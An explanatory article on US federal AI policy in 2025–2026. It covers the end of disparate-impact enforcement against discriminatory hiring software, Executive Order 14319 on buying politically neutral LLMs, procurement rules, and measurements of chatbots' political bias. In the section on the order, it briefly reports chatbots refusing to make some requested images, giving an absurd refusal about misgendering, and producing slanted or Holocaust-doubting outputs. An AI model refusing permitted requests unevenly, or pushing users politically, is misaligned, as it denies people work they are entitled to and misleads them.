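# AI ethics and algorithmic fairness in 2025: the US federal retreat and cooperation with AI safety advocates

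## Algorithmic fairness and the federal work on it that ended in 2025

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people justly, and of how to measure and correct unjust treatment. Employers, lenders, landlords and public agencies use software to rank or reject people, and much of that software bases its rules on records of past decisions. If those records reflect a pattern of exclusion, the software can repeat it even if no one intends it to.

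Suppose an employer screens applicants with such a model, and it passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's pass rate is then 70% of the men's. Since 1978 federal agencies have used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which flags a selection method when one group's pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's. The rule flags this model because it passed fewer than 48 women. Yet nobody set the model to prefer men, and sex may not even be among its inputs. Perhaps it gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in employment, which more women have because more women take time out to raise children.

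US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination against a person because of a protected trait. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful, whatever the intent, if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The hiring model poses a disparate-impact problem. Software can also be used for disparate treatment. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 after the government alleged that it had programmed its system to reject women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over.

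A ratio of 0.70 may reflect a real requirement of the job, so it does not prove that a model is unjust. Researchers have proved that when groups differ in how often their members succeed, an imperfect score generally cannot meet several reasonable definitions of fairness at once, so someone has to choose among them.

Most people who study these problems belong to the AI ethics community, made up of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. The AI safety community is concerned mainly with people losing control of increasingly capable AI or misusing it catastrophically. In the sketch given in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers tend to attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, and ethics researchers to institutions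 that encode historical inequities.

By 2025, AI ethics researchers and AI safety advocates had been arguing for years. Ethics researchers made the distraction argument, that attention to speculative AI catastrophe draws resources away from harms happening now. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that it focused on hypothetical risks and ignored existing exploitation. Safety advocates made what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build into a model. The hiring example partly answers that complaint because a pass-rate ratio is easy to compute, though it is harder to decide which ratio is just.

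### The federal work and its withdrawal

In January 2025, federal fairness work relied on old civil-rights statutes and a few recent instructions. President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, which directed the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI, and the Attorney General to coordinate the agencies' civil-rights offices on algorithmic discrimination. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, so it served both fairness and AI safety advocates.

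The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells federal agencies how to carry out presidential orders, followed in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10. Agencies whose AI affected people's rights had to assess it for unequal effects, mitigate any discrimination they found, consult affected communities and notify people harmed by a decision. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against workplace discrimination, had published guidance in May 2023 on applying the four-fifths rule to hiring software. The EEOC warned employers that they could be liable even for a tool built by an outside vendor.

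A new president or agency head could withdraw almost all of this without Congress. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told officials to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. By the end of the month the EEOC had removed its AI guidance from its website. According to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency also withdrew a December 2024 fact sheet on wearable technology at work and eliminated the posts of many in-house statisticians and labour economists. The staff are probably the greater loss, because the agency can repost documents quickly, but a case about a hiring model requires people who can analyse the model's results.

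In March, changes began at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, which housed the AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration had created the institute to test advanced models. Will Knight reported in *Wired* that new agreements for the institute's outside research partners no longer included the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and instead included a request to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

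On 3 April OMB replaced M-24-10 with memorandum M-25-21, which kept more of the old structure than the rhetoric of the time suggested. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before using it, write an impact assessment that considers civil rights and privacy, monitor the system, maintain human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. But OMB no longer explicitly required agencies to assess equity, mitigate algorithmic discrimination, notify people of adverse decisions or let them refuse an automated decision where practicable. It also merged the separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. An agency using the hiring model would therefore still have to test it and hear appeals, but would not be explicitly required to compare men's and women's pass rates.

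On 18 April the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, announced that it was terminating grants that did not match its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and on misinformation. It did not single out algorithmic fairness, but an official can easily classify a project as DEI if it studies whether a model treats Black and white patients alike. It is hard to establish how many fairness grants ended for that reason.

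On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, the White House told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from the AI Risk Management Framework. Companies use the framework voluntarily, and its 2023 edition lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The plan did not order NIST to remove that entry. Also on 23 July, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, on political neutrality in the AI that agencies buy.

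Safety work lost its reporting rule and its centre was renamed, but it fared less badly than fairness work. Lutnick kept the centre testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the Action Plan promised research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, while fairness research received no comparable promise.

### Executive Order 14281 and the closed charges

The change with the widest legal reach came in an order that does not mention AI. Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 April 2025. Its stated aim is to end reliance on disparate impact throughout federal law "to the maximum degree possible". All agencies must "deprioritize" enforcement of any statute or regulation to the extent that it includes disparate-impact liability, and the order names the relevant section of Title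 VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

The Attorney General and the EEOC's chair had 45 days to review every pending investigation and lawsuit that relied on the theory. The officials responsible for housing, consumer finance and trade had the same deadline for reviewing their own proceedings, so the reviews covered credit scoring and tenant screening as well as hiring. All agencies had 90 days to re-examine court settlements and injunctions already in force. Trump also revoked presidential approvals, dating from 1966 and 1973, of parts of the Justice Department's rules under Title VI, which bars discrimination in programmes that receive federal money.

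The EEOC carried out the instruction through a memorandum of 15 September. According to the National Law Review's *Final Impact?* (2025), staff had to stop investigating disparate-impact charges by 30 September and close every pending charge that rested only on that theory. Charges that staff could dismiss on the merits by 31 October were exempt. The memorandum, first reported in Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), also set 31 October as the date for sending "right to sue" letters. A worker who receives one has 90 days to file in federal court.

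Leah Cross, one of the workers affected, had delivered packages for Amazon and complained in 2023 that the company's delivery quotas left drivers no time to find a bathroom. The quotas were neutral, but Cross said they fell harder on women. The EEOC interviewed Cross in January 2025 and closed the charge on 29 September. Cross then sued the agency, arguing among other things that it had made a rule without the three commissioners it needed for a quorum. Judge Trevor McFadden dismissed the suit on 25 November. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker’s Disparate Impact Lawsuit* (2025) reports that McFadden found the closed investigation was not an injury that gave Cross standing. The judge did not decide whether the EEOC may abandon a theory that Congress has written into law. If other courts take the same view of standing, few workers will be able to get a ruling on that question.

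### Who can still sue over the hiring model

An executive order cannot remove disparate impact from Title VII. The Supreme Court read the theory into the statute in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs that needed neither, and Congress wrote it into the Act in 1991. Private individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims for as long as courts accept them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Order Bars Disparate Impact Use From EEOC, DOJ Bias Cases*. State anti-discrimination law also remains in force, although Trump told the Attorney General to look for federal grounds for overriding state disparate-impact rules.

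So one of the 58 women whom the model rejected can go to court. The woman must still file a charge with the EEOC, collect the letter and sue in time. The case then proceeds in three steps, with the burden of proof moving between the parties:

1. The applicant must show that a particular practice, here the model, causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must show that the model is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
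3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The ratio of 0.70 is the initial evidence for the first step, but courts usually also ask whether chance could explain the gap. With 100 applicants in each group, the 18-point difference is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ninety. If the model had passed 30 of 50 men and 21 of 50 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the difference would be 1.8 standard errors, below the two that courts commonly look for. At the second step, the employer might offer a study showing that the model's scores predict later job performance. At the third, the applicant might produce a version of the model that ignores employment gaps, predicts performance equally well and passes 52 women, for a ratio of 0.87.

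Private plaintiffs have trouble getting pass rates, which the employer or its vendor holds. A rejected applicant knows only of their own rejection. The EEOC can demand the rates during an investigation, but a right-to-sue letter comes with no data, so a private plaintiff must usually persuade a judge that the claim is plausible before the employer has to hand anything over. This favours plaintiffs with well-funded lawyers and cases large enough to repay them. In May 2025, in one such case already under way, a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than a hundred jobs through the software company Workday's platform, notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join a disparate-impact claim about its screening tools.

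A state or city agency might investigate instead, but many depend on EEOC funding. The Nation (2025) reports that the EEOC would put any disparate-impact charges these agencies process through a special review, and that an agency can lose its certification and funding if its decisions differ too often from the EEOC's. Larger agencies may continue anyway, but smaller ones have begun to hesitate.

### The argument over disparate impact

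The administration believes disparate-impact liability causes discrimination. Trump's order defends "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes" and describes the doctrine as a "near insurmountable presumption" of guilt wherever groups differ in results. In this view, employers who fear a lawsuit start counting employees by race and give up useful tests, and applicants lose the chance to be judged on merit.

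The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) is the fullest statement of this argument. The office, which advises the executive branch on law, wrote the opinion, dated 9 June 2026, at the request of EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). After white candidates outperformed others on a promotion exam for firefighters, the city of New Haven threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The office says this shows how the law pushes employers to make decisions because of race. It argues that the government may not require such decisions directly and so may not induce them. The office adds that this pressure is widespread because nearly every hiring practice has an uneven effect on some group.

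Its remedy is to reinterpret the statute rather than declare it void. Disparate impact would serve only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. Selection procedures would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary, the plaintiff would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap, and any alternative would have to match the original in cost as well as results. Under this reading, the employer in the example could defend the model by saying that it helps sort many applications. The employer would not need the kind of validation study the EEOC's guidelines describe, for which the office counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation.

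Civil-rights lawyers answer that the administration misdescribes the disparate-impact test. An unequal result only opens the inquiry, and the employer wins if the practice measures what the job requires and nobody can offer a better one. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that this question is the whole point of the law and applies to a résumé-scoring program as well as to a written exam. She adds that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons the employer itself cannot explain. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, argues that deliberate discrimination may be impossible to prove even where it exists, because companies keep their data and model designs secret or the models are too complex to read. Some lawyers who defend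 employers agree about the practical consequence, including Brad Kelley of Littler Mendelson, who said in Law360's *Disparate Impact Shift May Prevent EEOC Action On AI Bias* that anyone going after AI "probably" has to use disparate impact.

The critics describe the law correctly. The three-step test, which the Office of Legal Counsel itself sets out accurately, does not create an insurmountable presumption. The argument from incentives is harder to dismiss, because validation is expensive and a cautious employer may well prefer to adjust its numbers. But existing law already limits that response. The white firefighters won in *Ricci*, and since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. The employer in our example therefore could not lawfully lower the pass mark for women and could only change what the model measures.

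The administration's theory makes even that doubtful, which brings the dispute into the daily work of fairness research. The office holds that a race-neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and it cites with approval a decision that extends similar reasoning to sex. On that reasoning, an engineer who drops employment gaps from the model so that more women pass might be discriminating against men. Yet the statute's third step encourages employers to adopt exactly such alternatives. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and a company that wants to correct its software has reason to ask a lawyer before it measures anything.

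Making intent the test creates another difficulty, because a model has no motive and an employer that buys one may know nothing about how it works. If liability requires a strong inference of intentional discrimination, the employer in the example would probably not be liable unless someone showed it the gap and a remedy with no drawbacks, and it refused to adopt the remedy.

### Enforcement by late 2026

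The withdrawal continued well after the charges closed. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC then adopted an enforcement plan that put intentional discrimination first, and that Kalpana Kotagal, its only Democratic commissioner, objected, citing the spread of AI hiring tools with "inherent biases". In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

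The June opinion does not bind courts, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that they can still lose a Title VII case on this theory. Agencies have nonetheless treated the opinion as settled. In July the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, cited it when deleting references to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. OPM kept the requirement that federal hiring tests be job-related. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent its own proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's published agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Other agencies that adopted the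 guidelines could continue to apply them. The EEOC has no power under Title VII to issue binding rules on what counts as discrimination, so the guidelines have always been advisory, and a plaintiff could still show a court the ratio of 0.70 after their repeal.

Data may be harder to replace. On 21 July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which private employers with at least 100 workers, and federal contractors with at least 50, break down their staff by race and sex. The agency has collected them since 1966. Lucas argues that the reports may "encourage employers to engage in discrimination" (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*). The EEOC has used the reports to decide where to look, though they could not have exposed the hiring model by themselves because they do not contain applicants' pass rates.

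The agency still sues employers. Littler (2026) counts about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, close to the previous year's figure. But the kind of discrimination the agency pursues has changed, and Lucas has publicly urged white men to bring complaints.

The Supreme Court could change the law. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, where a group of parents contends that a race-neutral policy was meant to disadvantage Asian American children. A lower court had dismissed the case because those children were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*).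 The case does not arise under Title VII, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could affect how disparate impact works in employment.

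## Executive Order 14319 and the attempt to buy politically neutral AI

While federal agencies were abandoning much of their work on discriminatory software, the White House turned to political bias in AI. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which requires agencies to buy only politically neutral large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from vast amounts of text and generate written answers to prompts.

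### The text of the order

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) opens with three examples of AI models that Trump considers biased. One changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in the images it generated. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump names no companies, but the first example matches Google's Gemini, which Google stopped from generating images of people in February 2024. Two of the examples concern images, but the order covers only agencies' purchases of LLMs, which it defines by their written answers.

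Trump blames these failures on DEI and defines the term broadly. In AI, it covers suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often each race or sex appears in a model's outputs, and discriminating by race or sex. It also covers the "incorporation" of concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. The definition groups falsehood and discrimination, which few people would defend, with ideas that social scientists use to explain inequality.

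An agency employee might ask an LLM why the hiring model in the previous section passed fewer women than men. The LLM might answer that the model penalizes gaps in employment, which is a fact about the software. It might add that managers' unconscious bias could have affected the old performance ratings the model learned from. That may also be true, but unconscious bias is one of the concepts listed in the order, and Trump does not explain whether an LLM "incorporates" a concept by mentioning it.

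The order sets two conditions, the Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** LLMs must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** LLMs must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

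These conditions apply only to federal purchases. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market, and he told OMB to allow for technical limitations, give vendors some latitude and make suitable exceptions for national security systems. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as test results or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Taken alone, this provision would let a developer sell a slanted model as long as it disclosed the slant. That conflicts with the demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and nothing in the order reconciles the two.

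A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If it fails and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays for removing the model.

### What OMB told agencies to request

Trump gave OMB 120 days to turn the principles into instructions. Memorandum M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), came out on 11 December, three weeks late. It covers every LLM an agency buys, including one built into a larger product. When an agency invites bids, it must request four items from the vendor:

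1. an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
2. a model, system or data card, which usually summarizes the training, known risks and test scores;
3. resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which an email inbox is enough.

Established developers already publish most of this on their websites. An agency that wants more assurance can ask how the developer trained the model to be factual, what the system prompt contains, which outputs the filters block and whether any training took place abroad. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. That wording covers US states as well as foreign countries, and OMB issued the guidance on the day Trump signed an order against state AI laws.

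How much documentation an agency should request depends on how it will use the LLM. OMB suggests that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for an LLM that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, and that an agency may need more documentation for a chatbot that serves the public.

The further items include the results of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB gives the example of "prompt pairs", and the only pairs it mentions are on political topics. Fairness researchers have long used paired tests, in which they send out two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or give a model two such prompts, and compare the responses. Model cards also came from fairness research. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed them in 2019, partly so that developers would report how well a model works for different groups of people. Vendors can now use both tools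 to show that their models are politically neutral.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report biased outputs. OMB also told them to state in contracts that the requirements are "material to eligibility and payment", so that they could end a contract if a vendor refused to correct a violation. The phrase could also expose vendors to fraud suits, because a company can be sued for knowingly misstating something material to a federal payment. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB renews it.

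OMB restated the neutrality principle almost word for word but left out "such as DEI". The omission made the instructions sound less partisan, but it could not change the executive order. The first contract language that followed restored the phrase.

### From draft clause to contract

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, so its wording reaches most civilian buyers. On 6 March 2026 it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft applied to AI systems in general, so it would have covered software like the hiring model. GSA restored "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as the example of a dogma and dropped the exception for judgments that users request or can see. It also reserved the right to test systems with its own benchmarks and keep the methods secret, so a vendor's product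 could have been suspended over a test the vendor had never seen.

GSA had released the draft as part of a routine contract update. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) warned that the agency had left very little time for comment. GSA soon extended the deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). Other agencies went ahead without it. On 8 May, two months after OMB's deadline, the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own letter on buying LLMs under the principles.

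In June GSA published a revised draft that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, covered only LLMs. Companies still objected. In FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) counted more than 75 comments. One contractors' coalition wrote that firms reselling or integrating other companies' models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its own platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything another company's probabilistic system does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Business Software Alliance wanted the principles limited to "commercially reasonable efforts". The companies had a commercial interest in lighter terms, but their practical point was sound, because a reseller cannot retrain a model and OMB had conceded that vendors further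 from the developer would have less information.

GSA conceded much of this at the end of September. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their LLMs accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. If the government ends an order for cause, the contractor's liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the order's value. However, GSA kept the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can now suspend a model at any time. In the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the contractor fixed the problem.

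The clause took effect on 19 October as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations. A formal rule is to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). GSA could not abolish the requirement, though, because Trump's order still binds agencies. If asked, contractors must still supply documents and test methods tied to the principles.

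Within a month of each other, GSA removed most of the principles from its standard clause and the Pentagon gave its buyers ready-made text for enforcing them. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy had already redefined "responsible AI" as AI free from "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with its answers, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, criticizes the strategy for making "model objectivity" a main purchasing standard without defining it. On 20 October, the department's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, issued three templates: a form on which an office chooses what information to demand, standard wording for inviting bids, and contract language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that Tenaglia told buyers compliance was mandatory but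 they could adapt the wording to each purchase. Neither GSA nor the Pentagon told vendors which test they would have to pass, or with what score, to count as neutral.

### Whether anyone can measure neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI cannot be perfectly neutral, in the sense of not favouring some political viewpoints over others. The middle of any spectrum is itself a political position, the paper argues, so moving a model there replaces one leaning with another. Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that some people reject. Neutrality is also technically difficult because people with opinions write the training data and rate the answers, and because an LLM's output varies from one run to the next, so a model that is balanced on average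 can still give a slanted answer.

This would defeat a demand for perfection, but Trump did not make one. It is a bigger problem for the ban on "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments, because Fisher and colleagues point out that outsiders can never fully establish a decision-maker's intent. An agency that finds a slanted answer cannot tell from the answer whether a developer intended it.

Neutrality can still be a matter of degree, and the same researchers describe eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, offer a related fact, present every reasonable view, or take a side and label its slant. Across many answers, a developer can make the model treat all users alike, let it mirror each user's politics, or publish its known biases. Across the market, users can choose among models with different leanings.

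Each method has a drawback. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, a model that answers "the current share is 30%" may seem to endorse 30%. A model that presents every view may give weak claims the same standing as strong ones. Treating all users alike and mirroring each user are nearly opposite, yet both can be called "neutral". Trump's order also mixes these methods, because its disclosure provision resembles publishing a model's biases, while a "nonpartisan tool" sounds more like a model that treats everyone alike.

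Fisher and colleagues tested models available in early 2025. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of questions about political opinions, which they counted as good behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also presented several views on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where they wanted a direct answer. Whether a model should present several views thus depends on whether the question counts as open, and someone has to decide that before scoring the model.

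AI companies have made that decision for themselves. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias as any of five behaviours: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side of a legitimate dispute, and refusing political questions without good reason. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models, the worst of which reached 0.138. The models gave more biased answers to charged liberal prompts than to charged conservative ones.

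OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. The total includes recipes, computer code and other nonpolitical answers, so the estimate doesn't measure how often answers to political questions show bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month before OMB's memorandum, uses the paired method. Testers gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair asking for help with the same topic from opposing political sides, and a Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A check with GPT-5 as judge gave broadly similar results. The company acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political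 bias" and that other measures might give quite different results.

In June 2026, The Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and sorted the arguments in their answers into left and right. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 43% and Grok 4.3 40%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. The percentages correspond to about thirty questions, so Claude and Grok differ by a single answer.

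The Post had told the chatbots to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A later replication with two of the models removed these conditions in steps, and the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell each time:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | similar | 38.0% |
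| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step removed questions on which one party's voters mostly reject the answer assigned to their side. For instance, the Post had treated support for conquering new territory for its resources as the right-leaning position, but most Republicans would reject it. A tight word limit does provide some information, because it shows which argument a model keeps when it has room for only one, but few federal employees will ask for policy advice limited to 30 words. The test is a poor basis for cancelling a contract, because its result falls from 80.0% to 34.0% when the tester deletes instructions that never mention politics.

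But the leftward preference did not disappear. In the same replication, AI judges checked the answers that remained after the last step for subtler signs of it, such as giving one side's arguments more weight. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were only mildly left of centre, and the judges placed 10.5% solidly on the left. A vendor could therefore describe the same GPT-5.5 answers as 15.8% biased or 72.6% biased, depending on whether bias means omitting the other side or preferring one.

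Accuracy may explain some of that preference. Climate change, vaccines and tariffs divide the American parties, and a model that reports the expert consensus on them will often sound liberal. The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. In such cases truth-seeking and neutrality require different answers, and neither Trump nor OMB explained which should take priority.

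### The case for the order and the case against it

The measurements support part of Trump's complaint. Models in these tests lean to different degrees, but usually to the left. Fisher and colleagues cite experiments in which biased LLMs changed users' political opinions. A government that buys a chatbot for millions of employees and citizens has good reason to want one that does not push them towards a party, and any buyer may specify what it wants. The order also does not restrict models sold to other buyers.

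Conservatives doubt that companies can be trusted to test themselves. MRC Free Speech America (2025) rejected OpenAI's finding that bias appears mainly under emotionally charged prompts, because MRC had gotten slanted answers from prompts it considers entirely neutral. One was a request for a one-word answer on whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown. That wording forces the model to take a side, a more extreme form of the weakness in the Post's test. Still, the worry about self-testing is reasonable, and critics of the administration share it.

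In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Merve Hickok (2026) of the Center for AI and Digital Policy supports neutral AI as a goal. Hickok's central objection is that OMB accepts vendors' own test scores and sets no minimum level of detail for model cards. A vendor can satisfy the requirement with generic answers. Hickok also objects that reports of bad outputs go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. That is only partly right, because OMB also told agencies to collect reports from their own staff, though it created no such channel for the public.

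Disclosure also may not protect users. Fisher and colleagues review studies that found biased models can sway people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias. If so, a vendor could comply with the transparency requirement by publishing a slanted system prompt, and its model could still sway users.

Other critics fear that officials will use a vague standard to reward friends and punish opponents. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wants the government to test for bias but told Will that "unsolicited ideological content" could become code for views an administration dislikes. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that all but Grok had changed little as Washington's politics shifted. They warn that pressure on companies to please officials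 by making models more conservative would undermine public trust.

Grok is also the best evidence that enforcement may be selective. Civil-society groups, including Hickok's, told OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing outputs about a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Yet when Hickok wrote in March 2026, the administration had imposed none on xAI, Grok's developer, and was expanding the model's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. xAI's 18-month federal contract dates from September 2025, so agencies may not have to press it to accept the new terms until 2027.

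## Two books against AI hype and the FAccT conference in Athens

In his order on political neutrality, Trump took for granted that federal agencies should buy LLMs. Two books published two months earlier, in May 2025, gave reasons to doubt that. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote *The AI Con* to persuade readers that most products sold as AI do not do what companies promise. The journalist Karen Hao wrote *Empire of AI* about OpenAI and the people harmed by its growth. In June, researchers presented experiments on some of the same questions in Athens at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading research conference on AI ethics.

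### The argument of *The AI Con*

Bender and Hanna start from the difference between a word's form, which is its spelling or sound, and its meaning, which is what somebody uses it to talk about. Fluent speakers take in both together and seldom notice the difference. Bender explains in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that a language model has only the form. It models which pieces of words tend to appear with which others in its training text, and repeatedly picks a likely next piece. The result looks like something a person might write, so readers imagine someone who meant it. Bender and Hanna call this a "parlor trick" in *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job, Your Brain*. Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had made a similar case in a 2021 paper that called LLMs "stochastic parrots" because they produce language by probability and without understanding.

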